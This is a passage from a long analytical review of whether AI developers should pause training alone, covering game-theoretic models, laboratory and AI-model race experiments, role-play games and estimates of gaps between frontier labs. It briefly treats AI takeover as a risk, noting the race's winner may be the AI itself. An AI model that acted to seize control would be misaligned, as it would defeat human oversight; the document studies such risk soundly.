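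One argument against pausing alone is that careful companies that stop now would have no lead to give them time for safety work later, and careless companies would reach the dangerous point first. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, gives an economic version of this argument. Precautions are costly, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks.

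Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the argument can be. Suppose a global pause has a 10 percent chance of happening and would give humanity a 90 percent chance of survival, while Plan C, followed otherwise, would give it 60 percent. The overall chance of survival is then 63 percent, with 54 points coming from Plan C. If a campaign for lone pauses raised the chance of a global pause to 15 percent, it would still do net harm if it cut the chance of survival under Plan C by more than about 2 points. For someone who thought Plan C offered only a 20 percent chance of survival, the threshold would be about 4 points, or a fifth of that chance.

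Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause may well fail, so people should prepare for Plan C too. But he expects that moderate efforts to get companies to stop would help both plans. Alexander also says SURA has become the consensus in online communities that worry about AI. *AI 132 part 2 actively making it worse* reports an informal poll on the effective altruism movement's forum that found less support: 26 percent wanted to stop or pause AI globally, and 13 percent wanted a pause even if it was unilateral.

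Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases, a group that considers itself good speeds up to beat one it considers bad. A trailing developer that distrusts the leader can reason the same way, and then both race.

In a later reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeats that he wants a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, one among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might not manage it. But he does not think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails, and he compares a lone halt to Ukraine giving up its war or a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace compares the careful companies to a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, promising to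 restore democracy afterwards.

### Irving's version with a way back

A company that pauses can restart its training runs, whereas surrender and disarmament are hard to reverse. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, thinks Alexander chose to attack a weak version of the unilateral pause, and he describes a stronger one in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026).

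A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped training its most advanced models, and perhaps also small experiments meant to make AI more capable. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and projects, and offers to work with other companies and countries to improve the definition later. It moves staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If this does not lead others to pause, it resumes training.

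This supplies the plan that Alexander says is missing. If the attempt fails, the company loses some months of progress but stays in the race. A leader with a short lead, though, could lose all of it in a few months. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety, which would be a problem for Plan C too. The lead over China may be longer. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the leading American companies could slow down together for a month without losing it.

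### Whether "I will if you will" is easier to obtain

Alexander thinks it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause alone. One reason to agree is that a company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop when its rivals do, and the promise requires nothing of it until they act. Irving answers that the promise is not strictly easier to obtain, because it commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence that it has to interpret with game theory, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

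Irving's point is strongest when a company has to keep its promise. A company can stop alone knowing only what its own teams are doing, but to stop when a rival does, it has to decide what counts as the rival stopping. If the rival finishes a large training run and starts no new one for six weeks, that could be a pause or an ordinary gap between projects. Executives would have to halt expensive work based on a judgement their own colleagues could reasonably dispute.

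Suppose two companies would each stop if they were 90 percent sure the other had stopped, but secrecy means neither can be more than 70 percent sure. Even if both made sincere promises, they would keep racing. If one stopped first and let inspectors in, the other might become sure enough to follow.

Governments have the same difficulty. The Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility studied a case in which world leaders would rather pause if they were confident that others were pausing too, or that they would catch cheats reasonably soon. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the group thinks a pause of at least ten years is feasible in that case. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train advanced AI, and chips useful only for running approved models would gradually replace most or all existing ones. These changes would make it much safer to act on a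 conditional promise, but no company could arrange them alone.

Under Irving's plan, the company may also face ambiguous evidence, because it has to decide later whether others have followed. But while it is unsure, it can stay stopped until a deadline, whereas a company that has only promised to stop if others do keeps racing. Companies may still be more willing to sign a conditional promise, partly because they can always say that the evidence is not good enough yet.

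### Grace's doubt about the arms race

Alexander had already argued against slowing down in 2022. By Grace's summary, he warned that a campaign to slow AI would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies. Grace replied by using three simple games to question whether the situation is an arms race at all.

In the arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side with more weapons takes the other side's belongings, which are worth 10, so building is always the better choice. In what Grace calls the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so a rival's existence is no reason to build. In the game between these extremes, disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening if either side builds. The table shows one side's average payoff in that game.

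| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Do not build** | 0 | −10 |
| **Build** | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt described earlier.

Grace's game has equal players, but it is easy to adapt to a leader and a laggard. Suppose the laggard is sure to end up with fewer weapons. It loses 10 whether or not it builds, and building adds 1 to its losses, so it should stop whatever the risk of disaster. If the laggard builds, the leader should build too unless the risk is above 95 percent. If the laggard has visibly stopped, the leader should build only if the risk is below 45 percent. So when the risk is between 45 and 95 percent, the laggard's decision to stop makes stopping the leader's best choice too. If the loss from disaster is 100 instead of 10, the 45 percent threshold falls to about 8 percent.

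This works because the laggard is certain to lose. Grace is cautious about stopping in the hope of changing the mind of a rival already racing, but thinks it could work if the two sides also talk. Grace adds that many countries have held back from valuable technologies, such as human cloning, without any explicit agreement. That shows restraint is possible, though no country could have hoped to control the world through cloning.

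*Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) says that in this race, unlike an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI itself. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI too little would be far worse than stopping it too much. Grace also thinks a world that stopped would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time.

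### Belrose's warning about the less careful

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) is about government-imposed pauses, but companies would face some of the same problems. One is that safety researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on. Belrose says the field achieved little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when it had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and that a pause would bring back those conditions. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, but a company that paused in late 2026 would leave them with much stronger models, so this objection is now somewhat weaker.

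Belrose also warns that a pause would create an overhang of computing power, but this is a much smaller problem for a short trial than for a long ban. Belrose assumes that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years. At the same rate, a three-month pause would add only about 7 percent. Even if a company's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, three months would add about 41 percent.

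The most serious objection to a pause by the leader is that it favours less careful developers. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to join labs in countries without a pause, some of them working remotely from home, while governments there encourage investment in AI to get ahead. The leader then has to end its pause before those labs catch up. A trailing developer has no lead to lose, so its pause has no such deadline and does not put anyone else in first place. Its pause still benefits less careful developers if it was more careful than they are, or if its researchers move to a reckless competitor.

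In a note later added to the top of the post, Belrose says a global pause that achieves its supporters' goals is unlikely, and would do more harm than good even if it were possible. Enforcing a global pause, unlike a voluntary pause by one company, would require global institutions powerful enough to raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

### What a trailing developer risks in a trial

Alexander's reasoning can also support a pause from behind. Plan C works only if a careful leader has time for safety work. Suppose that leader is one month ahead of its only pursuer, which stops for three months. The leader can stop for the same three months and still be a month ahead. Decker's argument also supports this, since a larger lead lets a company take more precautions. If the leader is reckless and the pursuer is careful, Alexander's objection applies in full.

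A developer that is six months behind and pauses for three months would be about nine months behind when it resumed, if the leader kept going at the same pace. It could keep running its existing products during the pause, as an imaginary supporter of a pause points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. Moving staff to products, as Irving suggests, could even increase sales. Any safety research done during the pause would keep its value if the leader used it.

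The greater danger is that the company might be unable to resume. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to recover after a pause. The forum post is about the whole industry, but a company that stopped alone could be worse off, because investors could move their money to its competitors. Even if Grace is right that the world would restart, this company might not be able to.

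### Whether the laggard still has to be sure of losing

The earlier calculation of when a laggard should stop assumed that it would never restart. Suppose instead that it resumes if the leader does not respond, but stays out for good if the leader does. It should try a pause when its chance of winning is below

T / (1 − (1 − p)k),

where T is the old limit, p is the leader's chance of responding, and k is the share of its own chance of winning that the laggard keeps if it has to resume. The table uses the same values as the first example, in which the leader's pause cuts takeover risk from 30 to 20 percent and losing safely is worth half as much as winning.

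| Leader's chance of responding | Laggard cannot resume | Laggard keeps half its chance | Laggard keeps 80% of its chance | Laggard loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 5.1% | 14% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 7.9% | 14% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 12% | 14% |

Being able to resume helps most when the leader is unlikely to respond, because the laggard will then probably need to resume. But even if a trial pause did the laggard no harm, it could not raise the limit above 14 percent, because the laggard has to give up its chance of winning if the leader does respond. So the laggard's first condition, that it cannot catch up, becomes less strict but still applies.

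The laggard could offer less than a permanent exit. In Irving's plan, the company that stops first asks its rivals to pause too, but it doesn't promise to leave the race. Suppose the leader and the laggard pause together, takeover risk falls from 30 to 20 percent, and they resume where they left off. A laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning then has an expected payoff of 0.48, compared with 0.42 from racing throughout and 0.40 from leaving for good while the leader pauses. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.63 to 0.72. If pausing alone and failing to persuade the leader to join would cut the laggard's chance of winning to 16 percent, the attempt is still worthwhile as long as the leader has more than about a 19 percent chance of joining.

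A trailing developer with a reasonable chance of winning could propose a joint pause, even though it should never leave the race permanently. But the benefit may not last, because once both developers resume, the leader has a pursuer again and may rush through the dangerous stage that follows.

### Whether the leader would believe it

In the 2023 debate over AI pauses, Manheim objected that a halt by one company "is not credible without assurances". Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, thought "not credible" was too strong. An option to resume doesn't affect whether inspectors can confirm that a company has stopped, but it makes it harder to believe that the company will stay stopped. Under Irving's plan, the company keeps its researchers and computers and could resume training within days. A trailing company that only wanted to slow the leader down could announce the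 same pause.

A promise never to resume may be even harder to believe than a conditional one, since a laggard would be tempted to break it if the leader kept racing. Under a conditional plan, the laggard announces what it would want to do anyway. The plan also gives the leader a reason to hold back, because doing so keeps the laggard out of the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard that has stopped for good has nothing more to offer the leader in return for holding back.

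The threat to resume racing works only if the leader is worried about the laggard. A laggard with almost no chance of winning risks little by pausing, but the leader may not care whether it comes back. A laggard that is close behind has more influence, but also more to lose if the leader ignores the pause.

The trial also has to last long enough for the leader to notice it, check it and decide what to do. METR published its 2026 findings roughly seven to 16 weeks after the period or model they covered, so a three-month trial might be over before a similar report confirmed that it had begun. And if the laggard will resume after three months whatever happens, the leader may as well use the time to get further ahead.

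The laggard could instead set a deadline for the leader to respond and promise to stay paused for as long as the leader does. Both developers would need a standard that can be checked, such as no training runs above a certain size, with on-site inspectors to confirm it. The laggard could also rent out its training chips until the deadline, which would make it hard to restart early but still let it resume if the leader did not respond.

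## Experiments and simulated races

In the economic models, a trailing competitor may give up, wait or gamble. Researchers have put people, and more recently AI models, into simple races to see what they do. A pause from behind assumes that a developer that cannot win will stop trying, and that the leader will then slow down. The experiments test parts of this, but none was designed to test all of it.

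### A race between Safe and Unsafe

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the closest experiment to an AI race, which they describe in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Players also earned a small amount each round:

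| Own choice | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100, worth £2. If the players tied, they shared it. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, someone who won after playing Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

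Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general taste for gambling to affect how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time.

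The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. That group played Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it loses significance when the researchers control for other factors. The groups also differed in composition, with South Africans making up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

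### How much falling behind mattered

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In such an analysis, researchers look for patterns they did not predict.

The clearest pattern is that people played Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so (coefficient about 0.6, p = 0.002). For a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe, this means a 65 percent chance.

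The evidence on race position is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead reduced Unsafe play, with a coefficient of −0.296 and a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. When the analysis left out the player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and the p-value was 0.113.

Both coefficients apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For the other cases, the table below uses the first version to calculate how likely a player one step behind would be to play Unsafe, if the same player would have a 50 percent chance of doing so when level.

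| Previous round | Chance of playing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 57% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | 46% |
| Both played Unsafe | 45% |

When they were behind, people who had just played Safe took more risks, while people who had just played Unsafe took slightly fewer. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position for all these cases, players who were ahead seemed to play Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant at the usual level. The title is therefore too strong for the evidence.

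Some pairs may have played Unsafe more than others throughout. The analysis the researchers planned in advance accounts for this. In that analysis, the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls to 0.28 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064).

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), winners played Unsafe more often than losers, by 16 percentage points. But this follows from the rules, since both players have the same number of rounds and only Unsafe moves can put one of them ahead. Whoever is leading at any point has therefore played Unsafe more often so far, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put the player there.

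### Why this laggard had no reason to stop

In the forum argument, the laggard stops because an AI takeover would harm it too. In this experiment, the leader's setback did not harm the laggard, so the laggard had no reason to make the leader more careful.

Finishing second can be better than tying when the maximum risk is high. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the average under its rules, and the opponent always plays Unsafe. A player who does the same will tie, with an expected payoff of 6.8 if the maximum risk is 90 percent. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards will finish half a step behind and keep 16.6. If the maximum risk is 60 percent, the expected payoff from tying rises to 27.2, so it is better to keep up.

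Players also could not stop, because even Safe moved them forward. They could not send messages or make promises. A trailing player always had a chance to catch up. After the fifth round, a race that had not ended always had more rounds to come, and a player one step behind could draw level in two rounds if the leader played Safe in both. The experiment therefore never put a trailing player in a position where it was certain to lose.

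The results offer a little more evidence about how a leader might respond. If people match each other's moves, a player who switches to Safe may make the opponent more careful. But these players were responding to a rival who was still in the race, which is closer to pacing than to a pause from behind.

### When it pays to copy a rival

In evolutionary models, developers follow simple rules and gradually copy whoever is doing best. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move.

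Their results depend on how long the race lasts. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything developers earn along the way. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If every developer develops unsafely, they reach the prize in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 1.5 times as much per year before allowing for disasters. They would all do better by developing safely if the risk of disaster were above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33 percent.

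In the model, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78 percent. When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, developers end up unsafe although they would all be better off safe. Copying a rival's behaviour does not help in a short race, because a developer that starts safely against an unsafe rival is already behind when it reacts.

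In a long race, regular income matters more than the final prize, and both safe developers and copiers can do well. In one example with a 60 percent risk, unsafe developers dominate short races but lose out in long ones. This fits the difference between the forum argument, which has a single prize, and Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which profits continue.

These models are poor at predicting how often real people take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar one for their experiment, adding developers that start unsafely and then copy. Pham and colleagues report that, for maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, the model with its main settings predicts Unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time. Participants actually played Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The model comes closer when its developers respond only weakly to what they earn and often change strategy at random.

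### Whether followers give up

Patent-race experiments come closer to testing a hopeless position, in which Fudenberg and colleagues expect a follower to drop out.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested a version of this theory with 94 people in 470 races. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of money. In each round, players could buy no points, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8 units. If both players bought points, each received an extra one, to represent ideas leaking between companies. Players could see each other's past choices.

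The table compares the average number of points people bought per round with what the theory predicts.

| Position at the start of the round | Long races | Short races | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0 if at least two points behind |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 | 1 if at least two points ahead |
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 | 2 |

Followers spent less than leaders, but many did not give up. The averages overstate the disagreement with the theory because they include followers only one point behind, who in theory should sometimes keep trying. Still, players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time, and most followers who kept spending got nothing for it. One point cost only 1 percent of the prize, so even a small chance of winning may have seemed worth the money. An AI developer that hopes to control the future might reason the same way, even though staying in the race would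 cost it much more.

In Kassab and Xie's regression, leaders bought about half a point more after rounds in which both players had bought points than after rounds in which at least one had not. This is consistent with leaders slowing down when a follower stops, but it could also be habit, because the second group includes rounds in which the leaders themselves had bought nothing.

Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* and found only limited support for it. Contrary to the model's predictions, leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened.

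Other experiments came closer to what the theorists expected. By Kassab and Xie's account, Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition made laggards invest less and evenly matched firms invest more. Silipo (2005) let players choose to cooperate. Those who started level were more likely to do so, but they stopped as they neared the finish. This suggests that an agreement between close rivals could fail in the last stretch before superintelligence, when a pause would matter most.

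People who are behind seem to gamble in some contests but not in others. Reviewing earlier experiments, Fernández Domingos and Han say that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. However, *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* found no support for this among professional teams, even though a team behind in the final stage might seem to have nothing to lose.

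### When AI models run the race

In 2026 Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the Safe and Unsafe game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent, playing Unsafe nearly always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

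The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model played Unsafe without any description of its character and, in the last column, when its instructions gave it a strong taste for risk.

| Model and position | No character given | Strong taste for risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, leading | 20% | 63% |
| GPT-5-nano, last | 33% | 50% |
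| GPT-5.4-nano, leading | 84% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, last | 87% | 100% |

GPT-5-nano took more risks in last place only when nobody had told it to be bold. The reversal in the last column may occur because players who take more risks are more likely to become leaders, which was also a problem in the human races. Position made little difference to how much risk GPT-5.4-nano took.

The instructions had a much larger effect. Across the models tested, changing the character from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies ever use AI agents to advise them on a race, the advice might therefore depend more on how the company describes itself than on whether it is behind.

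It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. This model was not one of the seven, so its mistakes do not show that those models were equally confused. Still, a sensible-looking move is weak evidence that a model thought its strategy through.

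### Trailing teams in role-play games

Role-play gives a trailing side many more options. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, they divide their research effort and choose policies, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

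Most games had 8 to 12 players from AI companies, think tanks, universities, insurers and other groups. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few" games, a trailing government and its allied company attacked the leader, by hacking or military force, to stop it from finishing first. Teams also often stole the leader's research, so a team that was behind might still expect to catch up. These findings are discouraging, though the paper doesn't count how many trailing teams slowed down.

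The facilitators think runners-up attacked because they saw the leader's victory as a threat to their existence, or, in the race models' terms, because enmity was high. The facilitators came to regard an agreement letting the losing side keep its own government and values as critical to a good outcome. This supports the forum author's suggestion that a leader should reassure its rivals, although the facilitators doubt that anyone could guarantee such a promise.

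Leaders were no more restrained. Facilitators offered almost every team that was about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay, and no team delayed because of an immediate safety concern. But several teams often reached this point together on the last turn, when rivals were close behind and no turns remained to use the extra time. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of what a leader would do if its pursuers had stopped.

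Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one side usually cheated. When players did pause before reaching the most advanced AI, the game often ended better. The facilitators helped design the game and decided how events turned out, so this result partly reflects their own view of AI. They based their account largely on memory, and had written records for 17 of the 43 games.

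### What a direct test would need

Each kind of study has some of the features that a test of the pause from behind would need.

| Study | Can a follower be almost sure to lose? | Can the winner's disaster harm the loser? | Can a follower visibly stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassab and Xie's patent races | Yes | No, there are no disasters | Yes |
| Safe and Unsafe races | No | No | No |
| Intelligence Rising | Rarely, because followers can steal research | Yes | Yes, but it can also cheat in secret |

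The laboratory experiments have clear rules and enough players for statistical tests, but the players are strangers competing for a few pounds or dollars. The role-play games have better-informed players and a more realistic set of choices, but every game is different and the facilitator influences the result. The patent races are the better guide to whether followers give up, while the role-play games are more useful, if only as a warning, for considering what a frightened government might do instead.

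The Safe and Unsafe race would be a direct test if the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, some players started far behind, and either player could leave the race and be seen leaving by the other.

Suppose a trailing player has already earned 16, and whoever wins has a 60 percent chance of a setback. If the player leaves, the leader plays more safely and the chance of a setback falls to 30 percent. Ignoring earnings from later rounds, leaving is worth 11.2. Racing is worth 6.4 plus 40 times the player's chance of winning, so the player should leave if their chance of winning is below 12 percent. If there is only an even chance that the leader will respond by playing more safely, the limit falls to 6 percent. Researchers could vary the gap to put players on either side of these limits, then count how many leave and how many leaders then switch to Safe.

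## How far behind the laggards are, and whether leads last

In the laboratory races, both players could see exactly how far apart they were. Real developers have to estimate the gap from imperfect measurements and judge whether the winner would take everything.

### Four ways to measure a gap

The most common measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best public score rose by roughly 1.4 points a month between mid-2024 and October 2026.

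These scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives a margin of error for most models, often four points wide or more, which is about three months of progress. Tests also favour work that is easy to mark. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* warns against taking Kimi K3's benchmark results at face value. They suggested that the model, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, had caught up with the best American models. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding, where the leading closed models did best. The gap in useful work may therefore be wider than the gap in scores.

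A second measure is the number of months a follower takes to match a score that the leader has already reached. This is easy to understand, but it describes the past. A developer six months behind will not catch up in six months unless the leader stops improving. The measure also depends on release dates, so it misses any unreleased models the leader may have, which could be much stronger.

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take an expert 12 hours. For Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, the length was about five hours. But METR had few tasks that long, so the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If task length doubles every four months,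 as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates, that margin covers more than a year of progress, which is too wide to rank developers a few months apart.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is a poor guide to how good the model is. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1. R1 was released a month earlier, yet it scored slightly higher. Compute is more useful for judging what a developer could do next.

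### Where developers stood in October 2026

On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released the same day, and an OpenAI model had first passed its score exactly six months earlier. The Kimi score comes from a commenter replying to Abu Baker.

| Developer and best model | Score | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
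| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 169 | None |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 2 months |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 162 | 6 months |

Google's gap in months is its three-point deficit divided by 1.4 points a month, and it could change quickly. The Gemini model Google released in early September scored only 157. Mantell and Stewart's account of the leading models includes none from Meta or xAI (now part of SpaceX), which suggests that both were further behind than Google.

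The gap between the United States and China has been steadier. Every model to take first place since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, averaging seven. The best Chinese score was about nine points behind at the end of 2025 and seven in October 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

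### How often first place changes hands

The American companies overtake one another often. Epoch AI's scores make it possible to reconstruct who was in front for most of 2025.

| First place from | Model | Developer | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.0 | 141.8–146.1 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 | 145.1–149.4 |
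| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | None given |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 |

First place changed hands four times in eight months, and the leads that ended in that time lasted between 3 and 15 weeks. Some of these changes may not be real. Grok 4 scored less than one point above o3, well within the margin of error, so xAI may never have led. But it had at least come close, five months after releasing a model that scored about 139.

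Google still held first place at the end of 2025. OpenAI had it by 23 April 2026, and by October OpenAI shared it with Anthropic. There may have been other changes in between.

A trailing developer could easily misjudge its chances. In November 2025, Anthropic's best model scored 149.9, four points behind Google's, but less than a year later Anthropic was level with OpenAI and ahead of Google. If it had stopped in November because it thought it was beaten, it would have been mistaken.

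In October 2026, none of the three leading American companies could reasonably have put its chance of winning below 7 percent, the limit in the earlier example. A Chinese developer has more reason to think it will lose, since no Chinese model has come first in more than three years. But a long record of finishing second in ordinary competition is weak evidence of who will win a race that a new development might decide.

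### What lets a follower catch up

A follower can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson (2026) report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Published research also spreads quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Even a secret method can help followers once they know it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may cause its rivals to speed up too.

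They also think o1 shifted competition from computing power, where American companies had a large advantage, to methods, where Chinese companies could do original work. A shift like this could break the leader's third condition, that no new approach will give the laggard a chance of catching up.

Theft could close a gap faster than either. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Harjas argues that a government's hackers could do much more, and that if they stole an AI able to do research better than people, America would lose its lead just when it most needed that lead for safety work.

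In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that if followers depend on copying, their distance from a racing leader is a poor guide to how soon they would overtake one that stopped. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, staff and data from what those developers gain from the United States, including through distillation, smuggled chips and the use of American models in research. *America First* argues that, because of this dependence, slowing American companies would probably also slow open models elsewhere.

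This makes it safer for a leader to pause, up to a point. In Gan's example, the follower took twice as long to catch up once the leader had stopped. But a follower could keep copying already public models, and a pause would not prevent theft.

### What keeps a follower behind

Computing power is the most important advantage that a follower can't copy. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once.

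Even if China pooled all its computing power and five American companies split the US total equally, each company would still have almost twice as much as China. But the American advantage could shrink if the export controls failed. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers have already moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on factories, enormous investment and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. A lead in chips may therefore last much longer than a lead in models.

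Revenue can widen a gap between companies in the same country, because a company that earns more can buy more computing power, build better models and attract more customers. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold.

A follower that compares itself only with public models could underestimate how far behind it is, because part of the gap is in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress could look steady apart from a single jump in 2026 if one counts only public models, but that the acceleration at Anthropic is hard to dispute once its internal models are included.

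### When AI speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

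Bot Mutiny reports that the central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

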